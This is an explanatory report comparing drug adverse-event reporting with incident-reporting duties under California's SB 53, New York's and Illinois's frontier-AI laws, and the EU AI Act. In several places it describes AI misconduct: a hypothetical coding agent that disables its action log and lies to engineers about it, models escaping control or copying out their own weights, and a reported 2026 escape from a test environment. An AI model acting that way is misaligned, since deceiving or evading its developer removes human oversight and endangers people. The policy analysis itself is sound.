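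This requirement keeps rumours and duplicates out of the database. It also means that a report of one well-described patient can start the reporting period immediately, while a vague warning about twenty may not. Regulators partly fill this gap by separately requiring reports of information that doesn't concern an individual patient. Trial sponsors must report findings from animals, laboratory tests or other studies that suggest a significant risk to people, even if no patient has been injured. Some countries also require companies to report near misses, in which someone caught a medication error before the drug reached a patient, and these reports can leave out the patient.

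### When the clock starts

For a marketed drug, the reporting period starts on the day anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has the four items, which EMA calls "day zero". If a call-centre worker hears about a case on Friday, the period starts on Friday, even if the safety department first reads about it on Tuesday. Under the American rule, the 15 calendar days likewise run from when the company first receives the information.

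In trials, the 7-day clock for deaths and immediate threats to life starts when the sponsor first receives the information. The 15-day clock starts when the sponsor determines that the event qualifies, so a slow determination can postpone the deadline. The rule requires the sponsor to investigate promptly but doesn't define "promptly" as a number of days. The 15-day clock probably starts later because a trial sponsor has to judge causation before it knows whether it has anything to report, while a company that receives a doctor's unprompted report does not.

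New information about a case starts a new 15-day period for the follow-up report. If a case looked minor on Monday and the company learns a week later that the patient was hospitalized, the 15 days run from the later date. Correcting the company's own clerical error does not start a new period.

### A case worked through

Suppose a company began selling an arthritis drug last year, and its label lists hepatitis as a possible reaction. On 3 March a doctor phones the company to report that a 58-year-old woman who had taken the drug for six weeks turned yellow. He admitted her to hospital for three nights, and tests showed hepatic necrosis. She is recovering.

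The patient had a medical problem while taking the drug, so this is an adverse event. The company can identify a patient, a reporter, a drug and an event as of 3 March, so the 15-day reporting period starts that day. The event is serious because she was hospitalized, and unexpected because hepatic necrosis is more severe than the hepatitis on the label. The doctor phoned on his own initiative, so the company need not decide whether the drug was the cause. It must send FDA a report by 18 March, even if it suspects that alcohol caused her liver trouble.

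The table changes one fact at a time.

| What is different | What the company must do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The label already lists hepatic necrosis | Include the case in the next quarterly report | The event is expected |
| The label lists hepatic necrosis but not deaths from it, and she has died | Report by 18 March | A fatal outcome makes a listed reaction unexpected |
| The doctor treated her at home | Almost certainly still report by 18 March | Dying liver tissue would very likely count as an important medical event |
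| She had only a mild case of hepatitis and needed no treatment | Include the case in the next quarterly report | The event is neither serious nor unexpected |
| The doctor says only that "some patients" have had liver trouble | Ask for details | There is no identifiable patient, so the clock has not started |
| The doctor first describes only mild jaundice, and mentions the hospital stay and the diagnosis on 20 March | Report by 4 April | The new information makes the case serious and restarts the clock |
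| She was taking part in a study of the drug after its approval | Report within 15 days only if the company finds a reasonable possibility that the drug was the cause | The company did not learn of the event from an unprompted report |

Suppose instead that the drug was not yet approved, she took it in a trial, and the investigator's brochure lists only hepatitis. The sponsor must judge causation, which is fairly easy here because the rule lists a single liver injury as an example of sufficient evidence. The sponsor must then notify FDA and every investigator testing the drug within 15 days of deciding that the case qualifies. If she had been at immediate risk of death, the sponsor would also have to notify FDA by 10 March, seven days after the first call.

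The sponsor may not know whether she took the drug or a placebo, since many trials hide this from everyone involved. E2A recommends that the sponsor find out for that patient alone. If she took the placebo, there is usually nothing to report. If she had suffered a heart attack instead in a trial of people with heart disease, one case would not normally be evidence against the drug, and the sponsor would have to compare how often heart attacks occurred in the two groups.

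### Why one patient can be enough

Some conditions are so rare that a single case is informative. Suppose one person in a million develops a certain skin disease each year, and a trial gives a new drug to 2,000 people for a year. If the drug has no effect on the disease, the chance of seeing even one case in the trial is about 1 in 500. A single case would therefore be a strong reason to suspect the drug.

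The argument is somewhat weaker than it looks, because a sponsor watches for many rare conditions at once. With 500 conditions as rare as this one, the same trial would produce about one case of one of them by chance. That is a good reason not to condemn a drug on one case, but a much weaker reason not to report the case, since a report does little harm compared with a missed danger.

For marketed drugs, the rules don't require an event to be rare before it must be reported. A company that receives a single letter about liver failure may dismiss it, unaware that other doctors have written directly to the regulator or to another maker of the same drug. Only someone who can see all the letters can tell whether the case is isolated. If each company could wait for a second or third case before reporting, the regulator would discover the pattern later, or might never discover it.

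The FDA processed about 6 million adverse event reports a year across seven databases, covering drugs, vaccines, medical devices, food and other products. In March 2026 it launched a single replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. According to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the launch did not change what companies have to submit.

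Under the old system, a team of mostly pharmacists and physicians reviewed newly arrived cases each week, according to an FDA presentation. If reviewers see a possible danger, FDA adds the drug to a public list that it updates quarterly. FDA warns in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* that being listed does not mean the drug has the risk. Staff then investigate, sometimes with studies in other large databases. They may conclude that the drug is not to blame, or they may ask for more data, change the label, require a programme to manage the risk or, rarely, take the drug off the market. Reports from trials can lead regulators to limit or suspend the trial.

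FDA can also withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to keep the required records and make the required reports. The marketed-drug rule therefore has all four elements that Schwab and colleagues looked for in AI reporting provisions, including a consequence for noncompliance, which most of those provisions lack.

When FDA changes a label, it also affects how later cases are reported. If the arthritis drug's label had been changed in June to list hepatic necrosis, a second case in July would go into a quarterly report.

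## What US state laws count as a critical safety incident

Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), a reportable event is called a "critical safety incident". A single injury is enough for some kinds of event to qualify, while others require more than fifty casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have since adopted California's definition almost word for word.

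Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning and other later training. A frontier developer is "large" and has further duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A firm that only builds a product on someone else's model has no duty to report, even if the harm happens in its product.

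### Four kinds of incident

Counsel Stack, an online legal database, reproduces California's definition. An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any of these descriptions:

- Theft or tampering. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- Catastrophe. A "catastrophic risk", which the law defines separately, materialises and causes harm.
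- Loss of control. A frontier model escapes control and causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Theft, catastrophe and loss of control count only if they cause actual harm. Deception can count without a victim, but it must meet several other conditions. Suppose a coding agent inside an AI company switches off the log of its actions and tells the engineers that the log is still running. The agent has deceived its developer to avoid monitoring, and the situation was not a staged test. The company must still decide whether the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law provides no way to measure the increase.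 One company might report it because a model that hides small things may also hide large ones. Another might fix the bug and not report it, concluding that the model was never in a position to hurt anybody.

The deception category covers only deception of the developer. If an agent misled a customer's engineers to get around the customer's controls, the event would not qualify under this category.

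### What "catastrophic risk" means

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work on a model, or the model's storage, use or release, will materially contribute to one of two results. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

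- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Because of this list, the definition may exclude a very large loss. Suppose a criminal directs a frontier model through each step of a cyberattack that does $3 billion of damage, three times the threshold. The event probably doesn't qualify, because a human supervised the attack, nobody built a weapon, and the model did what its user wanted. The same damage would qualify if the criminal had given the model a target and left it to work alone.

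Apart from harm that really comes from other software, the law excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. It also excludes information from a model if people can find it in substantially similar form in a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis for legislators, makes the reason for this last exclusion fairly clear. An expert group that Newsom had convened advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that AI models add beyond older technologies such as search engines. A model adds little of this risk by repeating a poison recipe that anyone could copy from a library book.

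It is less clear whether a disaster just below the casualty threshold counts. Suppose a user releases a nerve agent with expert-level help from a model, killing 40 people and injuring no one else. On the more natural reading, no catastrophic risk has materialised, because the casualties did not exceed 50. But an official could argue that the release created a foreseeable risk of hundreds of deaths, and that this risk materialised even though a change in the wind kept the toll down. The wording leaves some room for that argument, but a company could reasonably rely on the first reading if it preferred not to report.

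### One injury or more than fifty

California's law therefore requires mass harm for a catastrophe but only one victim for theft or loss of control. In those last two categories, an injury such as a broken wrist would qualify, because the law requires only "bodily injury" and uses the word "serious" only in its definition of catastrophic risk.

Whether a developer must report an attack can depend on how the attacker got the model. If thieves steal a frontier model's weights and use the model to disable a hospital's computers, and one patient dies, the developer must report the theft. The developer would not have to report the same attack and death if a paying customer had caused them, because nobody would have stolen the weights, the model would have stayed under its user's control, and one death is far below the threshold for catastrophe.

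There is a decent argument for treating the two cases differently. A developer is responsible for guarding its weights and controlling its models, so even a small injury is evidence that its defences failed. Customers misuse AI models constantly, so a threshold of one injury for misuse could produce a very large number of reports. But if the purpose is to learn about failed defences, it is odd to wait for an injury, because a theft is equally strong evidence of weak security before anyone gets hurt.

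The state laws also leave out some single deaths that drug regulators would want to know about. If a person dies after months of conversation with a chatbot, the developer will almost certainly have no duty to report it under SB 53, because only one person died and the death did not involve theft or loss of control.

SB 53's chapter on whistleblower protection has a second definition of "critical safety incident," reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. Under this definition, theft of a model's weights counts if it leads to death, bodily injury, or any damage to or loss of property, however small. The definition also covers foundation models below the computing threshold. If thieves used stolen weights to defraud a bank of $5 million and hurt nobody, the theft would be a critical safety incident under the Labor Code but not under the reporting rules.

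This wider definition probably has little effect. The whistleblower chapter uses "critical safety incident" only to identify which employees it protects, those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. Under separate tests, their disclosures are protected if they concern a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. An employee who told the Attorney General about the bank fraud would not be protected merely because the fraud met the Labor Code's definition.

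### Reporting in California

Under the reporting section reproduced by Counsel Stack, a frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The report must include the incident's date, a short and plain description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents with models below the computing threshold.

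A drug company can report a case while denying that its drug was responsible, but an AI company has to explain why an incident qualifies, for example that its model escaped control and somebody was injured as a result. Lawyers will want to be very sure before they sign such a statement, and their review could take up much of the 15 days.

When a critical safety incident puts people in immediate danger of being killed or seriously hurt, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The event must already qualify as a critical safety incident, so a company that learns of a theft and has good reason to expect an attack tomorrow has no duty under this rule today, because nobody has been hurt yet. The Assembly committee seems to have understood the rule more broadly. Its example of an incident requiring immediate notice was a company's discovery that its model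 had helped develop a bioweapon. Under the enacted definition, that discovery would not be reportable until the weapon caused harm, unless one of the other categories applied.

Developers and members of the public can submit confidential reports through a portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

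Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office or the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it reviewed. The committee described this as a public summary, but the statute only requires the office to send it to the Legislature and the Governor. If only two or three incidents qualify in a year, the office may find it hard to write a useful report without revealing which companies were involved.

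Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large frontier developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries could alert the state to a danger before anyone is hurt, but they cover the company's assessment of risk, so a company could comply without describing a particular theft or failure.

The penalty for not reporting is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. AGORA's copy of the act shows that this penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A company with revenue of $400 million has the same duty to report but faces no civil penalty under the act for ignoring it. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A fine that small probably wouldn't persuade a company to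 report if it expected the report to be damaging, although the publicity from a lawsuit might.

### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the Legislature would rewrite it. She signed the rewritten text on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

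Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one regulatory template. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same four kinds of incident as California's law, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the same exclusions. The three laws differ mainly in how reporting works.

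| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (most provisions) |
| Reporting clock | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that establish a reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning facts that establish a reasonable belief |
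| Imminent death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
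| First annual summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

When a reporting period starts matters at least as much as how long it lasts. Suppose that on 1 June 2027 a developer receives police evidence that someone used a stolen copy of its model to injure a person, and on 22 June its lawyers conclude that this was a critical safety incident. In Illinois the report would be due on 4 June, because the evidence was enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. California's statute does not define discovery, so the report there would be due on 16 June if the company "discovered" the incident when it received the evidence, or 7 July if it did so when its lawyers reached their conclusion.

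New York's wording leaves a smaller gap. A developer must report within 72 hours of a determination that an incident occurred "or" within 72 hours of learning enough facts to reasonably believe that one did. The sensible reading is that the 72 hours begin at whichever comes first, since otherwise the second condition would have almost no effect. But a company that missed the 4 June deadline could argue that the word "or" allowed it to wait for its lawyers' determination. Illinois dropped the reference to a determination, which removes this argument.

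Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits, which large developers must commission every year from 2028. The auditors check whether a company complied with the part of the act on its published safety framework. That framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor could find that a company has no working process for identifying them. The duty to report incidents is in a different part of the act, and the act does not expressly require auditors to look for incidents that the company should have reported.

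New York's office can write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements, including for information reported after a critical safety incident. California's law gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power to add to the reporting duty.

### How increased risk dropped out of the definition

Earlier drafts in both California and New York covered events that had only made a disaster more likely. The first was California's SB 1047, which the Legislature passed in 2024. Its text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm. The incident had to involve a model acting autonomously without a user's request; the theft, leak, misuse or escape of its weights; a critical failure of its controls; or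 its unauthorised use to cause critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or other harm of similar gravity.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his main stated objection was that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of their use, and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. That objection concerns which models a law should cover and doesn't justify ignoring a theft until somebody is injured.

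His expert group then recommended incident reporting, and SB 53 initially defined reportable incidents broadly. The draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025 covered any unauthorised access to a foundation model's weights, even if it caused no harm. It also covered a model deceiving its developer, without requiring evidence of increased catastrophic risk. Loss of control was reportable if it damaged property, even if nobody was hurt. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk included models that only assisted in a cyberattack, and it allowed harm to be added up across a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct".

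By September the bill contained none of this. The committee said amendments had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", and one of the changes it listed limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed the bill, and three other business associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. One change broadened the bill by lowering the casualty figure from more than 100 people to more than 50.

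The industry reasonably objected to at least one part of the July draft, which, read literally, would have required a report whenever an employee opened a file of model weights without permission. A test of harm excludes such cases and is easy to apply, since a company can usually tell whether someone was injured more easily than whether a risk has grown. But lawmakers could have excluded these cases without waiting for an injury. SB 1047's test of demonstrably increased risk would have excluded the careless employee and still covered a theft by a hostile intelligence service. SB 53 uses a similar test for deception, so its drafters evidently thought that companies could apply one.

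New York's original bill was close to SB 1047. Its definition of a "safety incident" included known cases of critical harm and events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as the law firm Willkie (2025) summarised it. Penalties ran to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul opened negotiations by proposing text nearly identical to SB 53, and legislators won back a few stronger measures. The final law kept the original bill's 72-hour reporting deadline, but it refers to increased risk only in the category of deception.

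If a foreign agency stole a frontier model's weights and did nothing visible with them, SB 1047 and New York's original bill would very likely have required the developer to report the theft within 72 hours. The July draft of SB 53 would have required a report within 15 days. The laws that California, New York and Illinois enacted require an incident report only if the theft leads to an injury, a death or a catastrophe.

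SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar thresholds for inflation every year from 2026, but SB 53 has no such adjustment. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this duty doesn't cover the definitions of catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. The annual reports in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of the law.

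### Whether federal law has displaced the state duties

No federal law had displaced these duties by July 2026. Capitol News Illinois reported that when Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he said Congress and the president had so far been unwilling to pass similar legislation. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that the three states had essentially created a national framework without federal action.

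President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Gov. Kathy Hochul signed New York's AI safety bill, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

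All three states let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own if a state agency designates the federal rule as equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses this option would violate state law by breaking the federal rule. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required independent audits.

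SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. If a defence contract prohibited a developer from disclosing an incident to anyone outside the federal government, the developer would have a good argument that it need not tell California. The law also does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true even if the statute didn't say so.

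## What the EU AI Act counts as a serious incident

California counts casualties and dollars when it decides whether an AI catastrophe has occurred. The EU AI Act has no such figures. Its Article 3(49) lists kinds of harm, and for most of them one victim can be enough. An incident or malfunction of an AI system becomes a "serious incident" if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

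- somebody's death, or serious harm to somebody's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption in the running of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties in EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not define "incident" or explain what makes harm serious. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the most detailed reading so far, lists misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions. Almost any failure therefore counts as an incident or malfunction, much as almost any medical problem is an "adverse event" in drug safety. Whether it is a serious incident depends almost entirely on whether it leads to one of the outcomes listed in the Act.

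### Two duties to report

Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include those built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, and those for sensitive uses such as hiring, policing and access to essential services. The provider, the company that markets the system under its own name, must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) of the country where they occurred. If an organisation using the system, such as a bank or employer, notices a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, which the Commission takes to mean within 24 hours, and then the authorities.

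Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the market, to track and document serious incidents. Providers must report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

The duty in Article 55 depends on the model, not on what people use it for. California's law would almost certainly not cover the earlier example of a person who dies after months of conversation with a chatbot. Article 73 wouldn't apply either, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. But if the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk, and the model probably contributed to the death, Article 55 very likely requires a report.

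Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems, but Article 55 concerns the models that companies use to build those systems. The Commission acknowledges this gap and refers model providers to a voluntary code of practice and separate guidelines.

### "Directly or indirectly"

Under the Commission's draft, a malfunction causes harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, even if another person's decision comes in between. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result and chooses the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly harmed the patient. If a credit-scoring system wrongly marks somebody as unreliable and a bank refuses the loan, the system has indirectly caused the refusal. The draft counts only harm from uses that the provider intended or misuse that it could reasonably have foreseen, so harm from a user's unexpected error does not count.

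A likely causal link is enough, but the draft is unclear about how likely. The same sentence uses both "reasonably likely" and "more probable" than not to describe the chance that the malfunction caused the harm. The difference could matter a great deal in the first days after an incident. A provider that put the chance at one in three would have no duty to report under the "more probable" standard. A drug company running a trial would have to report on much weaker evidence.

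### Harm to health

The draft's list of serious harms to health is similar to the one drug companies use in safety reporting. It includes life-threatening illness or injury, admission to hospital or a longer stay there, treatment needed to prevent lasting damage, and birth defects. The Commission adapted the list from EU guidance on medical devices. As with drugs, one patient's hospital stay can be enough to count as a serious incident.

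The list is broader than the drug criteria in two ways. It includes temporary impairment of a body function, whereas the drug rules require a disability to be persistent or significant, so read literally it would cover a sprained wrist. It also explicitly includes serious psychological disease, and defines a disease as serious if it keeps a person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. This definition partly addresses the complaint by Gomez and colleagues that developers have no measurable standard for "serious". Distress after a data breach would probably not qualify, but depression that left someone unable to work would. Emotional dependence on a chatbot might qualify if it disrupted daily life badly enough.

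The Act also has no equivalent of the drug rule on expected events. If an AI system repeats a known error and hurts another patient, the provider has to report that case as urgently as the first.

### Infrastructure, property and the environment

A disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is serious and irreversible. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include the loss of patient records that nobody can reconstruct, contamination of water or soil, and damage to a power substation that would take years to replace. A three-day national blackout caused by an AI system would not qualify under this heading if engineers then restored the power completely, though any deaths during it would still count as harm to health.

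A provider may not know within two days whether the damage is permanent, but under the draft it should still send an initial report. This is sensible, and similar to the drug rule that a company should treat a reaction as unexpected when it is unsure.

Under the draft's main test, property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The cost is not decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A €100,000 repair to a €3 million machine would therefore fall short, at 3.3%, while destroying a €400 bicycle would qualify. According to a footnote, seriousness should generally also depend on the scale of the harm and its monetary value, which would presumably rule out the bicycle. Either way, the threshold is far below the $1 billion in the American state laws.

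For environmental harm, the Commission borrows criteria from two existing EU directives, including how large the damage is, how long it lasts, and whether it can be reversed. The draft's list of examples of environmental harm ends in an unfilled placeholder.

### Fundamental rights

The Act requires harm to health, property or the environment, and disruption of infrastructure, to be "serious", but sets no such threshold for breaches of fundamental-rights law. Under a literal reading, a hiring system that unlawfully rejected one applicant would therefore cause a serious incident. The European Commission reads the provision more narrowly, as covering only infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender and a credit-scoring system that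 excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that called for no action.

The worry about volume is a good reason for a limit, but this limit has weak support in the text of the Act, and a court could reject it. The draft also gives no number or proportion for "large scale". Its earlier example of indirect harm, in which one person loses a loan, is hard to reconcile with the requirement.

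A drug company can establish that an event was serious by checking whether a hospital admitted the patient, but no comparable record shows that somebody's rights were infringed. A lawful rejection of an applicant usually looks the same on paper as an unlawful one, and discrimination may show only when somebody compares the results for many applicants. Even then, courts may take years to settle whether the law was broken, while the provider has 15 days to report. The provider must also conclude that its own product helped to break the law, which is harder to report than a patient's hospital stay.

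In several industries, providers have to assess only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. The Act sets this limit for medical devices because device law already requires reports of injuries. The draft's misread scan illustrates indirect causation, but the company would normally report it under device law. The draft applies the same limit to many systems in finance and critical infrastructure, which have their own incident rules. A system that manages power cuts would come under Article 73 if, for example, it used a proxy for household income and systematically cut off poorer areas.

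The limit may leave a gap for infrastructure. EU cybersecurity law requires water and power companies to report significant incidents, but this duty falls on the utility, which may not be the maker of its AI system. Under another passage of the draft, if a utility reports an irreversible disruption, the disruption also counts as a serious incident for the AI provider. The Commission will have to reconcile the two passages.

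### Deadlines

Article 73 sets reporting deadlines, but Article 55 requires only that providers of general-purpose models report without undue delay. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, sets specific deadlines for those models. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

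| Outcome | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of practice (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement" | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

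A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states. The provider of a discriminatory hiring system used across the EU could therefore have 2 days to report the incident instead of 15.

The reporting period under Article 73 starts when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident, while the period under the code starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. If a company reads about a death on 1 March and finds conversation logs on 6 March that tie its model to the death, its report under the code is due by 16 March. The code also requires a report if the company only suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood", but it doesn't say whether such a suspicion counts as being "aware" and starts the clock. A company could therefore argue for a later deadline.

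Both regimes allow incomplete first reports. Companies that follow the code must update their reports at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and other companies how to report incidents directly. The American state laws have no requirements this specific.

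The European Commission published its template for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, says the Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though it remains to be seen whether that will hold in practice.

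The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches covers the theft of model weights and cases in which a model copies out its own weights. Unlike the three state laws, the code therefore appears to require companies to report a theft even if nobody has been hurt. But its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, and Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A company could argue that a theft is not a serious incident until it leads to one of the four outcomes listed in that article.

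Companies that follow the code have to include relevant data on near misses when they report a serious incident, but a near miss alone does not require a report.

A provider that breaks Article 73's reporting rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

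### What is in force in December 2026

The duty for general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect six days before that date, postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would apply them. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

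According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay covers only part of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so formally it already applies. But the article that determines which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part, so Article 73 has in effect nothing to apply to until December 2027. Of the two duties, only Article 55 has practical force in December 2026.

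Even after 2027, many systems may stay outside Article 73. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their designs later change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes much could remain exempt indefinitely.

Under the amending law, a company that makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national regulator. The same applies to high-risk systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

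### The complaint about vague words

*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an academic article written before the Act took effect, raised the question of how to assess the threshold for "serious" uniformly. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism of the Act's definition of a serious incident, because its vague and undefined terms confused companies trying to build reporting systems.

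The European Commission responded with draft guidance and asked companies for comments and examples until 7 November 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The guidance is reasonably useful on health, where companies can now check an incident against a list that makers of medical devices have long used, but on fundamental rights it mostly replaces one vague phrase with another.

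No final version of the guidance seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal for the amending law, still listed it as in preparation. Parts of the draft have since gone out of date. It lists machinery among the products covered by Article 73, but lawmakers have moved machinery to a group of products with their own rules, and the Commission must write equivalent duties for that group by August 2028.

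A larger limitation is that the draft doesn't cover Article 55, under which the Commission now has to apply the definition to real cases. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

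It is unclear whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese technology site, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A new model that escaped from a laboratory might therefore fall outside Article 55. Companies that signed the code would find this harder to argue, because they promised to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and the code counts versions without safety measures as part of the same model. The code's wording helps most when the escaped version belongs to a model already on sale.

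Another incident, known as "RubyGems", shows how much reporting depends on the company's own judgement. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv added that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

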